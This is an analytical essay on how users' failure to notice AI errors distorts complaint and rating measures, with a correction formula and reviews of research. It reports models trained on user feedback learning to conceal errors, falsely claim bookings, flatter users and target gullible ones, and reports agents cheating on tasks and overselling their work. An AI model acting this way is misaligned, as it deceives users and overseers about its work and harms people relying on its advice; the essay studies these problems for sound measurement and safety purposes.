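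Even Wen and colleagues' disputed numbers suggest that most undetected errors are hard to spot even without RLHF. With the task-specific reward, evaluators approved 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it, so RLHF accounts for a little over a third of the later wrong approvals. The other two settings give similar proportions. The reading model had also learned some persuasion before RLHF, because the researchers first trained it to imitate arguments from an earlier study of debate.

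Training can also make errors harder to notice when it doesn't reward answers for looking correct. In the OpenAI experiment on legibility, training for correct answers alone made solutions harder for people to assess. The tangled programs in Wen and colleagues' study could have a similar cause, or the 384-token limit could have produced them. A drop in detection therefore doesn't establish that a model learned to conceal its failures. Liang and colleagues' results are more specific, because the same model could identify the missing feature when asked directly but still told customers that the product had it.

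There is a strong case that training can teach models to hide their mistakes. Theory gives a reason to expect it, critics of the main experiment accept that the incentive exists, and small models have learned to make confident false claims when their rewards didn't depend on the truth. But the evidence that this explains much of what users miss in today's commercial models is weak, because it depends on reports like Greenblatt's and on extrapolation from small models. Developers who give graders better information may also avoid much of the effect.

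In either case, researchers can't measure the detection rate once for a task and reuse it for later models.

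## How unnoticed failures distort measured disappointment

If users miss more failures in one domain than in another, that domain can draw fewer complaints even when it has more failures. Complaints, like medical tests, can miss a real problem or flag one that isn't there. Epidemiologists have long had a formula to correct for these errors in tests.

### From failures to complaints

A hypothetical AI writes 1,000 pieces of code, of which 200 are wrong or useless by the best available standard. Its *true failure rate*, F, is therefore 0.2. Users notice and report 180 of these failures, so the detection rate, q, is 0.9. They also report 16 of the 800 good outputs, perhaps because they ran the code on the wrong file, so the *false alarm rate*, f, is 0.02. Measured disappointment, D, is then 196 complaints in 1,000 outputs, or 0.196.

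Every complaint is about either a failed output or a good one, so in general

D = Fq + (1 − F)f

The term Fq is the share of all outputs that failed and drew a complaint. The share of good outputs is 1 − F, so (1 − F)f is the share that were good but drew a complaint. The failures that users missed, F(1 − q) of all outputs, don't appear in D.

Suppose the same AI gives 1,000 pieces of advice. It fails twice as often, and users notice and report only 30% of the failures.

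| Invented example | Coding | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate, F | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Detection rate, q | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| False alarm rate, f | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Complaints about real failures, per 1,000 outputs | 180 | 120 |
| Complaints about good outputs, per 1,000 outputs | 16 | 12 |
| Measured disappointment, D | 0.196 | 0.132 |
| Failures that nobody reported, per 1,000 outputs | 20 | 280 |

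Users make about a third fewer complaints about the advice than about the code, even though the advice fails twice as often. The advice would have to fail 63% of the time to draw as many complaints as the code. A researcher who relied on complaints would conclude that the AI is worse at coding than at giving advice, and wrongly count this against the performativity hypothesis.

### When complaints reverse the order

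Without false alarms, D is just F × q. Coding then draws more complaints than advice if

F(coding) × q(coding) > F(advice) × q(advice)

which is the same as

q(coding) / q(advice) > F(advice) / F(coding)

So the order reverses when the ratio of the detection rates is larger than the inverse ratio of the failure rates. In the example, users are three times as likely to report a coding failure as an advice failure, but advice fails only twice as often. If users reported more than 45% of the bad advice, their complaints would rank the domains correctly. Equal false alarm rates make a reversal slightly easier, because subtracting f from both detection rates raises their ratio from 3 to about 3.1.

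False alarm rates can differ too. An honest career adviser might fail 20% of the time but often give good answers that people don't want to hear. If users report 30% of its failures and 15% of its good answers, they report 18% of its answers overall, so D is 0.18. A flattering adviser might fail 40% of the time, but if users report only 10% of its failures and 2% of its good answers, its D is 0.052. The honest adviser gets more than three times as many complaints per answer even though it fails half as often.

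Published satisfaction figures can lead to the same mistake. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* notes that satisfaction is highest where the stakes are personal or reflective, and lower for images and technical help, where precision matters. It calls this a clue for when to double-check ChatGPT's answers. But people don't notice failures equally well in every kind of task, so satisfaction may be a poor guide to what needs checking. Anyone can see that a picture of four friends has five people in it, while someone who gets bad advice about a friendship may never find out. People who follow the clue could end up checking the outputs whose faults they would have noticed anyway. ChatGPT may also be worse at images, but satisfaction alone can't show whether it is.

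*Working with AI* (2025) found a similar pattern in 2024 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Copilot did best at communicating, teaching and writing, and worst at generating images and analysing data. The study had users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it relied more on an AI classifier that judged whether Copilot had completed each task, because people who choose to give ratings may not be typical users. The two measures correlated well, above 0.75 across work activities. This is some evidence that the classifier measures something real, but a classifier that sees only the conversation could miss the same errors that users miss. People who read a different set of chatbot conversations also agreed little about which tasks the AI had completed, scoring 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

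Ratings can greatly overstate disappointment if disappointed users are more likely to leave them. Suppose 10% of conversations disappoint the user, and users rate 4% of those conversations but only 1% of the others. Then 31% of the ratings are negative. If disappointed programmers are more likely to leave ratings than disappointed people seeking advice, coding will look worse even if both groups are disappointed equally often.

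### When hiding failures lowers complaints

In these examples, how often a model fails has no effect on how easily users notice. If training also teaches a model to hide its failures, as it has in some experiments with small models, F and q change together. Let p stand for the amount of concealment, from 0 to 1, and suppose that F = 0.2 + 0.3p and q = 1 − p. Failures rise with p because a model that can get by on looking successful does less of the actual work. With no false alarms,

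D = (0.2 + 0.3p)(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.1p − 0.3p²

| Concealment, p | True failure rate, F | Detection rate, q | Complaints, D | Unreported failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 1/6 | 0.250 | 0.833 | 0.208 | 0.042 |
| 1/3 | 0.300 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 1/2 | 0.350 | 0.500 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

As p increases, failures keep rising, but complaints rise slightly, peak at p = 1/6, and then fall. At p = 1/3, the model gets exactly as many complaints as one that hides nothing, though it fails 50% more often. At p = 1/2, it fails 75% more often than the model that hides nothing and gets fewer complaints.

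The exact numbers depend on the invented equations. If failures rose more slowly, as 0.2 + 0.1p, complaints would fall from the start. Without false alarms, complaints fall whenever q shrinks by a larger factor than F grows.

The performativity hypothesis predicts both more failures and more concealment on work that training can't check. Users would then report a smaller share of the failures even as the number of failures grew, so complaints can be the weakest measure where the hypothesis predicts the most harm.

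Greenblatt's experience gives some reason to think the two go together. In his Redwood Research post, he reports that the models were most likely to skip tricky parts of a task where it wasn't immediately clear whether the work was complete. He also thinks AIs are improving faster at making their outputs seem good than at making them good, especially in hard-to-check domains. If he is right, complaints will fall faster than failures as models improve. This is one heavy user's impression, and nobody has measured p for a commercial model.

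### Correcting the complaint rate

Someone who knows q and f can work backwards from complaints to failures. Rearranging the formula gives

F = (D − f) / (q − f)

For the advice in the first example, this is (0.132 − 0.02) / (0.3 − 0.02) = 0.112 / 0.28 = 0.4, the true failure rate. The correction comes from Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how many people have a disease.

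Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate study, the test had detected 94.1% of infections and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from having tested only 32 uninfected people. If the test had wrongly flagged two of them instead of one, the estimate would have been below zero.

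An impossible result shows that at least one input is wrong. In the first example, if we assumed that users report only 10% of bad advice, the formula would give a failure rate of 140%. So either the 10% figure is too low, or the false alarm rate or the complaint rate is wrong.

For AI, low detection is likely to be the bigger problem. The correction divides by q − f, so it magnifies any error in the complaint rate more as q approaches f. The margins below are for 1,000 outputs and a false alarm rate of 0.02, using Edwards and colleagues' variance formula for known q and f.

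| Invented case | F | q | D | 95% margin of error in the corrected F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.196 | ±3 percentage points |
| Advice | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.132 | ±7 percentage points |
| Advice whose failures users rarely notice | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.032 | ±36 percentage points |

In the last case, when the corrected failure rate is 40%, the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 76%, even though the researcher knows q and f exactly. If q equals f, users are as likely to complain about a good answer as a bad one. D then equals f whatever the failure rate is, and the formula divides by zero.

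### Borrowed detection rates

To measure q, experts have to find the failures in a sample of outputs, and someone has to count how many of those failures users reported. If the sample is random, the experts have already estimated F directly, so the correction saves effort only if the same q holds for other outputs.

Measuring q only where it is easy and using that value everywhere can produce large errors. Applying the coding detection rate of 0.9 to the advice complaints gives a failure rate of 0.112 / 0.88, or about 13%, when the true rate is 40%. The researcher would still conclude that advice fails less often than code, and might be more confident because they had made a correction. Edwards and colleagues recommend using separate error rates for each group unless there is reason to assume the rates are the same.

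Researchers who use one AI to mark another's answers face this problem too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes the same correction for these marks, with the marking AI's error rates estimated from answers whose true quality is known. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction for failure rates, in the form used above, and notes that it assumes the marking AI does better than random guessing.

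A judge's error rates can depend on whose answers it marks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two AI judges mark answers by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to exam questions in mathematics and biology. He estimated Youden's J, which is the same as q − f here and equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one.

| Subject | Judge | q − f for Gemma 3's answers | q − f for Qwen 2.5's answers |
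|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones than they were with the other model. In one comparison, correcting the marks with the same error rates for both models made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. In Fiedler's simulations, the correction sometimes made the comparison less accurate than leaving the marks alone. His judges were AIs, but the arithmetic is the same for users. Detection probably differs between coding and life advice at least as much as it does between two models answering the same exam.

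No correction can help if nobody reports any failures. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automated quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations, but human review found 23 distinct defects in them. In a smaller batch, the gate had caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, or 22%. Using 22% as the detection rate in the formula with D = 0 still gives a failure rate of zero.

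The AI judge behind the gate wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded rule, so the notes had no effect. Complaint counts similarly miss bad answers when users recognise them but close the window without complaining.

All three researchers work for the company that built the agent, and a program generated the test conversations, with extra weight on difficult ones. A single analyst confirmed the 23 defects. Human reviewers also miss defects. When two people independently read 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, but only 8 conversations were flagged by both. If expert reviewers overlook some failures, F "by the best available standard" is also too low.

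### Bounds for an unknown detection rate

Nobody has measured the share of bad career advice that users report. The experiments on whether people notice errors mostly asked them to judge answers, without measuring whether they would then complain. Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible values when there is no good data on sensitivity, which corresponds to q.

With no false alarms, the advice in the first example has a D of 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12. If we know only that users report between 20% and 100% of failures, F lies between 0.12 / 1 and 0.12 / 0.2, or 12% and 60%. The lower end equals the complaint rate because there must be at least as many failures as true complaints. The upper end depends entirely on the lowest detection rate we are willing to consider.

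Wide bounds can still show which domain fails more often. Without false alarms, the code in the example has a D of 0.18. If users report between 80% and 100% of coding failures, the code fails between 18% and 22.5% of the time. Advice then certainly fails more often than code if users report less than 53% of its failures, and certainly less often if they report more than 67%. A rough study that found users report about 30% of advice failures would be enough to show that advice fails more often.

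### What users were promised

Disappointment also depends on what people expected. Greenblatt found Anthropic's models much more misaligned than he would have expected from their system cards, the reports developers publish about new models. In the Redwood Research post, he attributes this partly to his unusual way of using the models and partly to Anthropic relying too much on its own metrics and internal experience. He thinks these don't explain all of it, and that commercial incentives to understate problems may have contributed. If the system cards had reported more problems, the same behaviour would have disappointed him less.

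Expectations affect both q, the share of failures that users report, and f, the share of working answers they complain about. A programmer whose company bought an AI to replace an engineer may report nearly every fault and also complain about working code that isn't elegant. Someone who expected a rough draft will complain less about both. Suppose the AI fails 20% of the time in each case. If the programmer has q = 0.9 and f = 0.1, D is 0.26. If the person who expected a draft has q = 0.6 and f = 0.01, D is 0.128. The programmer complains roughly twice as often, although the AI's work is equally good in both cases.

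High expectations can also reduce complaints, because people who trust a tool may stop checking its work. The most heavily advertised product therefore won't necessarily get the most complaints. A survey could ask separately whether an answer was wrong and whether it was worse than expected, but users would still leave out the errors they had missed.

Expectations also change with experience, and people who have come to expect little are less likely to be disappointed. People may also stop giving an AI the tasks it does badly. *Working with AI* found that the activities Copilot could help with most broadly also tended to be the most common (a correlation of 0.64), and suggests that users have discovered where it is most useful. But people can only abandon tasks for this reason if they notice the failures. Over time, complaints about tasks with noticeable failures could fall even if the model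 didn't improve, while tasks with hidden failures would stay in the data.

### Why silence doesn't prove hidden failure

One objection is that this argument could make the performativity hypothesis impossible to refute. Its supporters can explain frequent complaints about advice by saying that the models are performing, and an absence of complaints by saying that the models are performing so well that nobody notices.

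The objection is right about that use of the argument. Few complaints can mean either that many failures were hidden or that the advice was good. In the concealment example, a model with p = 1/2 fails 35% of the time and has a D of 0.175, the same as a model that hides nothing and fails 17.5% of the time.

Hospitals have the same difficulty with reports of mistakes. *Psychological safety and patient safety* reviews research on whether patients are safer where staff feel able to speak up. It points out that a high rate of reported incidents may reflect openness. A low rate might reflect good teamwork, but staff could also be failing to report incidents or afraid to report them.

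Low detection weakens one piece of evidence against performativity. Suppose a researcher considers performativity and a capability shortfall equally likely explanations. Before thinking about detection, she estimates that the chance of few complaints about advice is 20% if performativity is the cause and 60% if a capability shortfall is. When few complaints arrive, her confidence in performativity should drop from 50% to 25%. Then she learns that users miss most bad advice and revises both estimates to about 80%. Her confidence should return to 50%, but she has no reason to raise it further.

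She also can't work out the detection rate from the hypothesis. If she assumes that advice fails 60% of the time and sees a complaint rate of 12%, she can calculate that users report 20% of failures. But using that 20% in the correction only returns the 60% she assumed. The estimate of q must come from a separate source, such as a study in which researchers know which answers are wrong.

The same caution applies to complaints that seem to support performativity. Greenblatt says in the Redwood Research post that the way he uses AI probably makes the problems more common and more visible. If he reports more failures than a casual user does, some of the difference may come from a higher q.

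An independent estimate of q makes it possible to refute the hypothesis. If users reported 90% of bad advice and complained about only 2% of all advice, at most about 2.2% of the advice could be bad, which would leave little harm for performativity to explain.

Users are also likely to notice some effects of faults they can't identify. Fernandez, who finds the case for apparent-success-seeking persuasive, writes that if he switched to a model without this problem, the apps he builds with AI might become more pleasant to use and easier to work with. He thinks he would probably notice, even if he couldn't say what had improved. A user like him might never report a failure but could still prefer the better model after trying both.

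## What happens when users' reactions guide training and products

Developers use ratings and complaints to change their models as well as to judge them. They can train a model on the ratings, so that a thumbs-up makes similar answers more likely. Their staff can also read complaints, look at what customers buy and decide what to fix. Training on ratings works even if nobody at the company understands what users liked, but someone has to identify a fault before staff can fix it. When users don't notice a failure, they don't prompt a fix, and they may even give the faulty answer a thumbs-up that is then used in training.

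### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days, after users complained about its tone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April update made its model more flattering. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had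 been limiting flattery. OpenAI does not estimate how much the clicks contributed on their own.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

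By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, the company could see the model wasn't behaving as it had hoped. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and restored the old version over the following day or so.

Users' reactions contributed to the flattery and later helped end it, probably because a click rates a single answer, and a single compliment is pleasant. Users can see the fault more easily when they have received the same compliment for ten different ideas, or when they remember how the model behaved the week before. If the model had become more flattering gradually over a year, users might not have protested. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over concerns about behaviour even when user tests look good, which would make it less dependent on what users notice.

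### Why flattering advice earns good ratings

The early testers' approval fits what Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In the last of their three experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. After eight rounds of conversation, people whose AI had endorsed their actions felt about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

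Flattery again earned higher ratings and made participants more willing to come back. Many described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The harm showed up in the messages they wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral version, so part of the gap in ratings may come from people's dislike of criticism. All the participants were in the United States, and the researchers recorded what participants intended to do about the conflict, not what they later did. But a developer who trained on these ratings would have rewarded the replies that left people less willing to apologise.

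Some simple arithmetic shows how missed failures weaken training on ratings. Suppose that every user rates every answer, and that an answer earns +1 if the user is content and −1 if the user complains. Users complain about a share q of failed answers, so a failed answer earns on average

(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

They also complain about a share f of good answers, so a good answer earns 1 − 2f, which is 2(q − f) more than a failed one. With the invented figures used earlier for code (q = 0.9, f = 0.02), this advantage is 1.76. For advice, with q = 0.3 and the same f, it is 0.56. Ratings would still push the model towards good advice, but about a third as hard as towards good code.

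The push can also reverse if users treat honest and flattering answers differently. In the earlier example of two advisers, users complained about 15% of the honest adviser's good answers and only 10% of the flattering adviser's failures. An honest success then scores 0.7 on average and a flattering failure scores 0.8, so training would favour the failure. Most real users never click either button, and developers such as OpenAI combine ratings with other signals. Those signals can correct the ratings only if they distinguish good advice from bad.

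### Models trained on simulated users

Researchers had shown this kind of failure in small models some months before OpenAI's update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another AI.

In one setting, the user wanted to book something such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model told them about the error. Over a few rounds of training, the model learned to stop mentioning it. It sometimes claimed that the booking had gone through and sometimes acted as though it had never tried to book. It also learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A real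 traveller would discover a false booking at the airport at the latest, but by then their rating would already have been used to train the model.

The researchers then tried having a second AI, GPT-4o-mini, read each training conversation and remove those in which the model had behaved harmfully. This stopped the model from learning to claim false bookings, but it learned instead to steer users away from booking at all, which the filter often let through. Users might never recognise this as a failure, whereas they would eventually have discovered that a booking was false.

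In another experiment, which resembled therapy, some simulated users gave good ratings when the model encouraged them to do things such as take drugs, while the rest preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. A company that looked at average satisfaction would have seen nothing wrong, since 98% of users received appropriate advice and the other 2% were pleased. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the change either.

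Williams and colleagues simulated their users, and they concede that the simulations were unrealistic in some settings. The descriptions of susceptible users hinted at their gullibility, though the result held without that hint. Conversations lasted only one or two turns. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by today's standards. The experiments are best read as an early demonstration of what training on ratings can do, and they don't estimate how often it happens in commercial products. They also suggest an advantage of using hired raters, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it and so can't learn to treat gullible raters differently.

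### Looking for flattery without waiting for complaints

A developer can also search conversations for a fault that users don't report. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) randomly sampled a million conversations with the company's Claude models from March and April 2026. After keeping only one per user, it found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or how to talk to someone they were attracted to. An automatic classifier then checked these for signs of sycophancy, such as failing to push back or praising an idea more than it deserved.

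| Conversations | Share with sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|
| All personal guidance | 9% |
| Spirituality | 38% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| Guidance where the user pushed back | 18% |
| Guidance where the user didn't push back | 9% |

Anthropic decided to work on relationships instead of spirituality because far more people asked about them. Relationship questions made up 12% of the guidance conversations. The classifier flagged Claude's replies as sycophantic in a quarter of these, which was about a third of all the sycophancy it found. Often Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In other conversations, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

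Users' reactions also seem to influence a model within a single conversation. People objected to Claude's answers in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains, and flattery was more common when people objected. Some of these users may have been right, but the classifier was meant to detect excessive agreement, not every change of mind.

To reduce the problem, Anthropic wrote artificial relationship scenarios in which the user pushes back in the ways it had seen. Claude gave two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Anthropic then had the new models continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and less often in other domains too.

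This repair didn't depend on a customer complaining that Claude had taken their side too readily, so it is a good example of how a company can act on failures without relying on users' reactions. However, Anthropic acknowledges that other changes between the two models may have produced some of the improvement. The test also used only conversations from people who had clicked a feedback button, so it missed any flattery that didn't prompt a click. And the classifier could rate only Claude's behavior because it had no information about how things turned out, so a response could pass for holding its position and still be wrong about someone's marriage.

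The company doesn't know what people did after getting the advice. Some had told Claude they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. These users are probably among the least likely to find out about a mistake, since they have no doctor or lawyer who might correct it.

### Faults that customers can point to

Companies also have commercial reasons to fix their products, even if they never train on ratings. In his recommendation of Greenblatt's post, Fernandez argues that these reasons are weak for apparent-success-seeking. AI companies mostly fix problems that customers can point to, but apparent-success-seeking does its damage where customers can't tell that the work is bad. Those customers don't complain, so the company is under little pressure to fix it.

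He himself replies that people may still move towards a better model without knowing what makes it better. He expects this pressure to be real but weaker than the pressure from complaints.

The reply works best where hidden faults eventually add up to something users notice. A programmer whose AI skips the difficult parts of each job will end up with software that breaks whenever someone changes it. After a month with a more careful model, the difference may be obvious even if no single fault was. Bad advice doesn't add up in this way, because most people make a decision such as opening a café only once. Users who compare models can also prefer the worse one. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the flattering model, and Naveed and Fain's found the accurate assistant less satisfying. If customers chose between models on that basis, the market would move towards the worse adviser.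 Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will reduce sycophancy, and they call for audits of models' behaviour before release.

Many of the customers AI companies care about are businesses, where the person who uses the AI often isn't the one who suffers from its mistakes. Fahn and Li describe how this discourages checking. Before AI, a long and polished report was an imperfect sign that its author had worked hard on it. Now anyone can produce one with little effort, and only careful checking reveals whether it is good. But firms reward people for the documents they deliver, and hardly anyone sees the hours a colleague spent finding an error, so employees have good reason to produce more and check less.

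In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a 237-page government report. The report cited papers that don't exist and misattributed a legal quotation, apparently because of AI. Adding an AI checker may not help much, since people tend to look less carefully once they believe a system has already checked the work.

Fahn and Li recommend that firms promote people for catching subtle errors and for challenging plausible but wrong conclusions. Where possible, firms should also decide in advance what would count as a correct result, as good software teams do when they write tests before the code. If more employees looked for errors, AI companies would hear about more of them and have a commercial reason to fix faults that now go unnoticed. The obvious risk is that people who earn promotions by finding errors will also report trivial or imaginary ones, so that, in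 the terms used earlier, f would rise along with q.

Fahn and Li expect firms that do neither to give people narrower jobs made up of work that is easy to specify and check. The AI's failures would then be easier to see, but only because firms had stopped attempting the work that depends most on judgement. Fahn and Li argue from incentives and offer no measurements of their own, so how far firms are already moving in this direction is an open question.

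### Greenblatt's forecasts and the newer models

In his Redwood Research post of April 2026, Greenblatt also expects commercial pressure to fix the faults that are easiest to notice and measure. AI companies have a particular reason to fix them because they use their own models for research, and a model that overstates its results wastes their time. But he points out that a company could fix the problem for itself by collecting good training data on the tasks it cares about, most of which are fairly easy to check. Work that is harder to check might then improve very little.

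His forecasts follow this pattern. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work, which is harder to notice. He thought similar misalignment would very likely persist on the work that is hardest to check, where checking an answer may be little easier than producing it.

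The forecasts assume that the tasks get harder as the models improve. A model that handles every task from April 2026 perfectly could still fail the test if it misrepresents its work on the new tasks at the edge of its ability.

Greenblatt had already seen Opus 4.6 leave tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5, but cheat far more. This is consistent with developers fixing visible faults first. However, the comparison is weak evidence, because he attributes most of the improvement in completeness to the newer model's ability to keep more text in view at once, and he began giving the AI tasks that invite cheating at about the time he switched models.

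Anthropic described its next model, Mythos Preview, as its best-aligned so far on essentially every dimension it could measure. Greenblatt, working only from published documents, guessed that it would be somewhat but not hugely better on his kind of work. One reason was that the model still cheated about 20% of the time on impossible tasks when clearly told not to, much like earlier models. He also suspects that companies improve whatever they measure, and the gains may not carry over to unusual work.

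Later reports point in different directions. The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview was mocked by Greenblatt and Kokotajlo* draws on the system card for Opus 4.7, which devotes about ten pages to misalignment in Mythos Preview. The post finds these problems similar in spirit to the ones Greenblatt had described. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, which summarises Anthropic's account of a newer model, reports that honesty has improved quite a bit. Both rely on Anthropic's own testing, a kind of evidence that Greenblatt found too favourable for the previous models. Outside Anthropic, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. These reports do not settle the forecasts, which run until April 2027.

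### Outcomes that arrive later

Some advice becomes easier to judge with time, so developers could ask users to report back after six months on what happened, or have the AI suggest a date for the report. They could then reward advice for its results instead of the impression it made.

Luck makes a single result a poor guide to the quality of the advice behind it, but many results together can show which advice works better. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ventures succeed 60% of the time after good advice and 50% of the time after bad. A developer comparing the two kinds of advice would need nearly 400 outcomes for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only one user in 20 reports back, the developer would have to give each kind of advice to almost 8,000 people. That is a lot for an academic study but very few for ChatGPT, which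 had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A bigger difficulty is that the users who report back may not be typical. A café owner whose business failed may have cancelled the subscription, or may return only to complain. If failures go unreported more often than successes, the developer will still reward bad advice, even after waiting six months for feedback.

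Some outcomes can avoid this problem because they don't depend on the user. If someone asked in March whether interest rates would rise by September, the developer can look up the answer in September and use the question to train a later model, provided that model hasn't already had access to the answer. This doesn't work for the café, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the owner had kept to one branch.

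The delay also has to be long enough for the harm to appear. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who did enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. A follow-up the next day would have rewarded the same advice, and detecting the damage from smoking might take decades.

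Greenblatt raises a more speculative worry about training on real use over long periods. If a company rewards a model according to whether anyone ever finds a fault, the model may learn to do better work or to produce faults that stay hidden for longer. Checking later would help in the first case but could make the problem worse in the second.

Waiting to collect users' reactions doesn't help with conceptual work that has no outcome, and users often misread the outcome of personal advice. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should help reduce flattery that users grow tired of. But if a chatbot persuades someone not to apologise to a friend, they may lose the friend, remain certain they were right, and still be satisfied with the advice years later.

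## Measurements that do not rely on users noticing

Users who never learn that a chatbot gave them bad advice can't report it, so researchers have to find such failures in other ways. They can ask experts to check the work, plant errors, or wait to see how the advice turns out. These methods show how often a model fails and how often people notice. To find out why it fails, researchers have to run further tests on the model.

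### Expert review

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing credits for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers, and so were unusually well qualified to judge, then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference.

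The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, but hadn't made real progress on the questions. One reviewer called the choice of experiments "bizarre". The other objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no such signal could work.

Kirgis and colleagues blame poor judgement and a lack of creative problem-solving, which would be shortfalls in capability. They found no significant reward hacking in the logs. The agents started with more marketable claims but dropped them when experiments went against those claims. The agents also reported that their own AI reviewer still rated the papers below the standard for acceptance. A model trained only to look successful would have been unlikely to do either.

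Some evidence points the other way. The agents presented weak negative results as substantive findings, and they answered serious criticism by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Some project collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result resembled reward hacking. But the agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had nothing worth publishing.

This kind of review takes experts days, so the project covered only two papers, plus a rerun of one with GPT-5.6 Sol. The rerun had similar problems. The reviewers could have been biased because they knew an AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Blind review would remove the first bias, but it can be inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter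 of the decisions.

Evaluators can also disagree about plain facts. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, three evaluators with different levels of experience checked the same 70 chatbot answers. The beginner found factual errors in 46% of them, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. The error rate from an audit with only one of these evaluators would therefore depend on which one it used.

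### Matching experts' verdicts with users' reactions

An audit could measure how many errors users miss by recording an expert's verdict and the user's reaction for every answer. Tests of GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using the British government's published guidance, come close to this. The government invited 1,000 people to take part in an early pilot and had experts assess the system's answers at each stage of development, according to *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Government Transformation's *Government chatbot trial reveals accuracy issues* reports that 70% of users in the pilot found the answers useful and 65% were satisfied.

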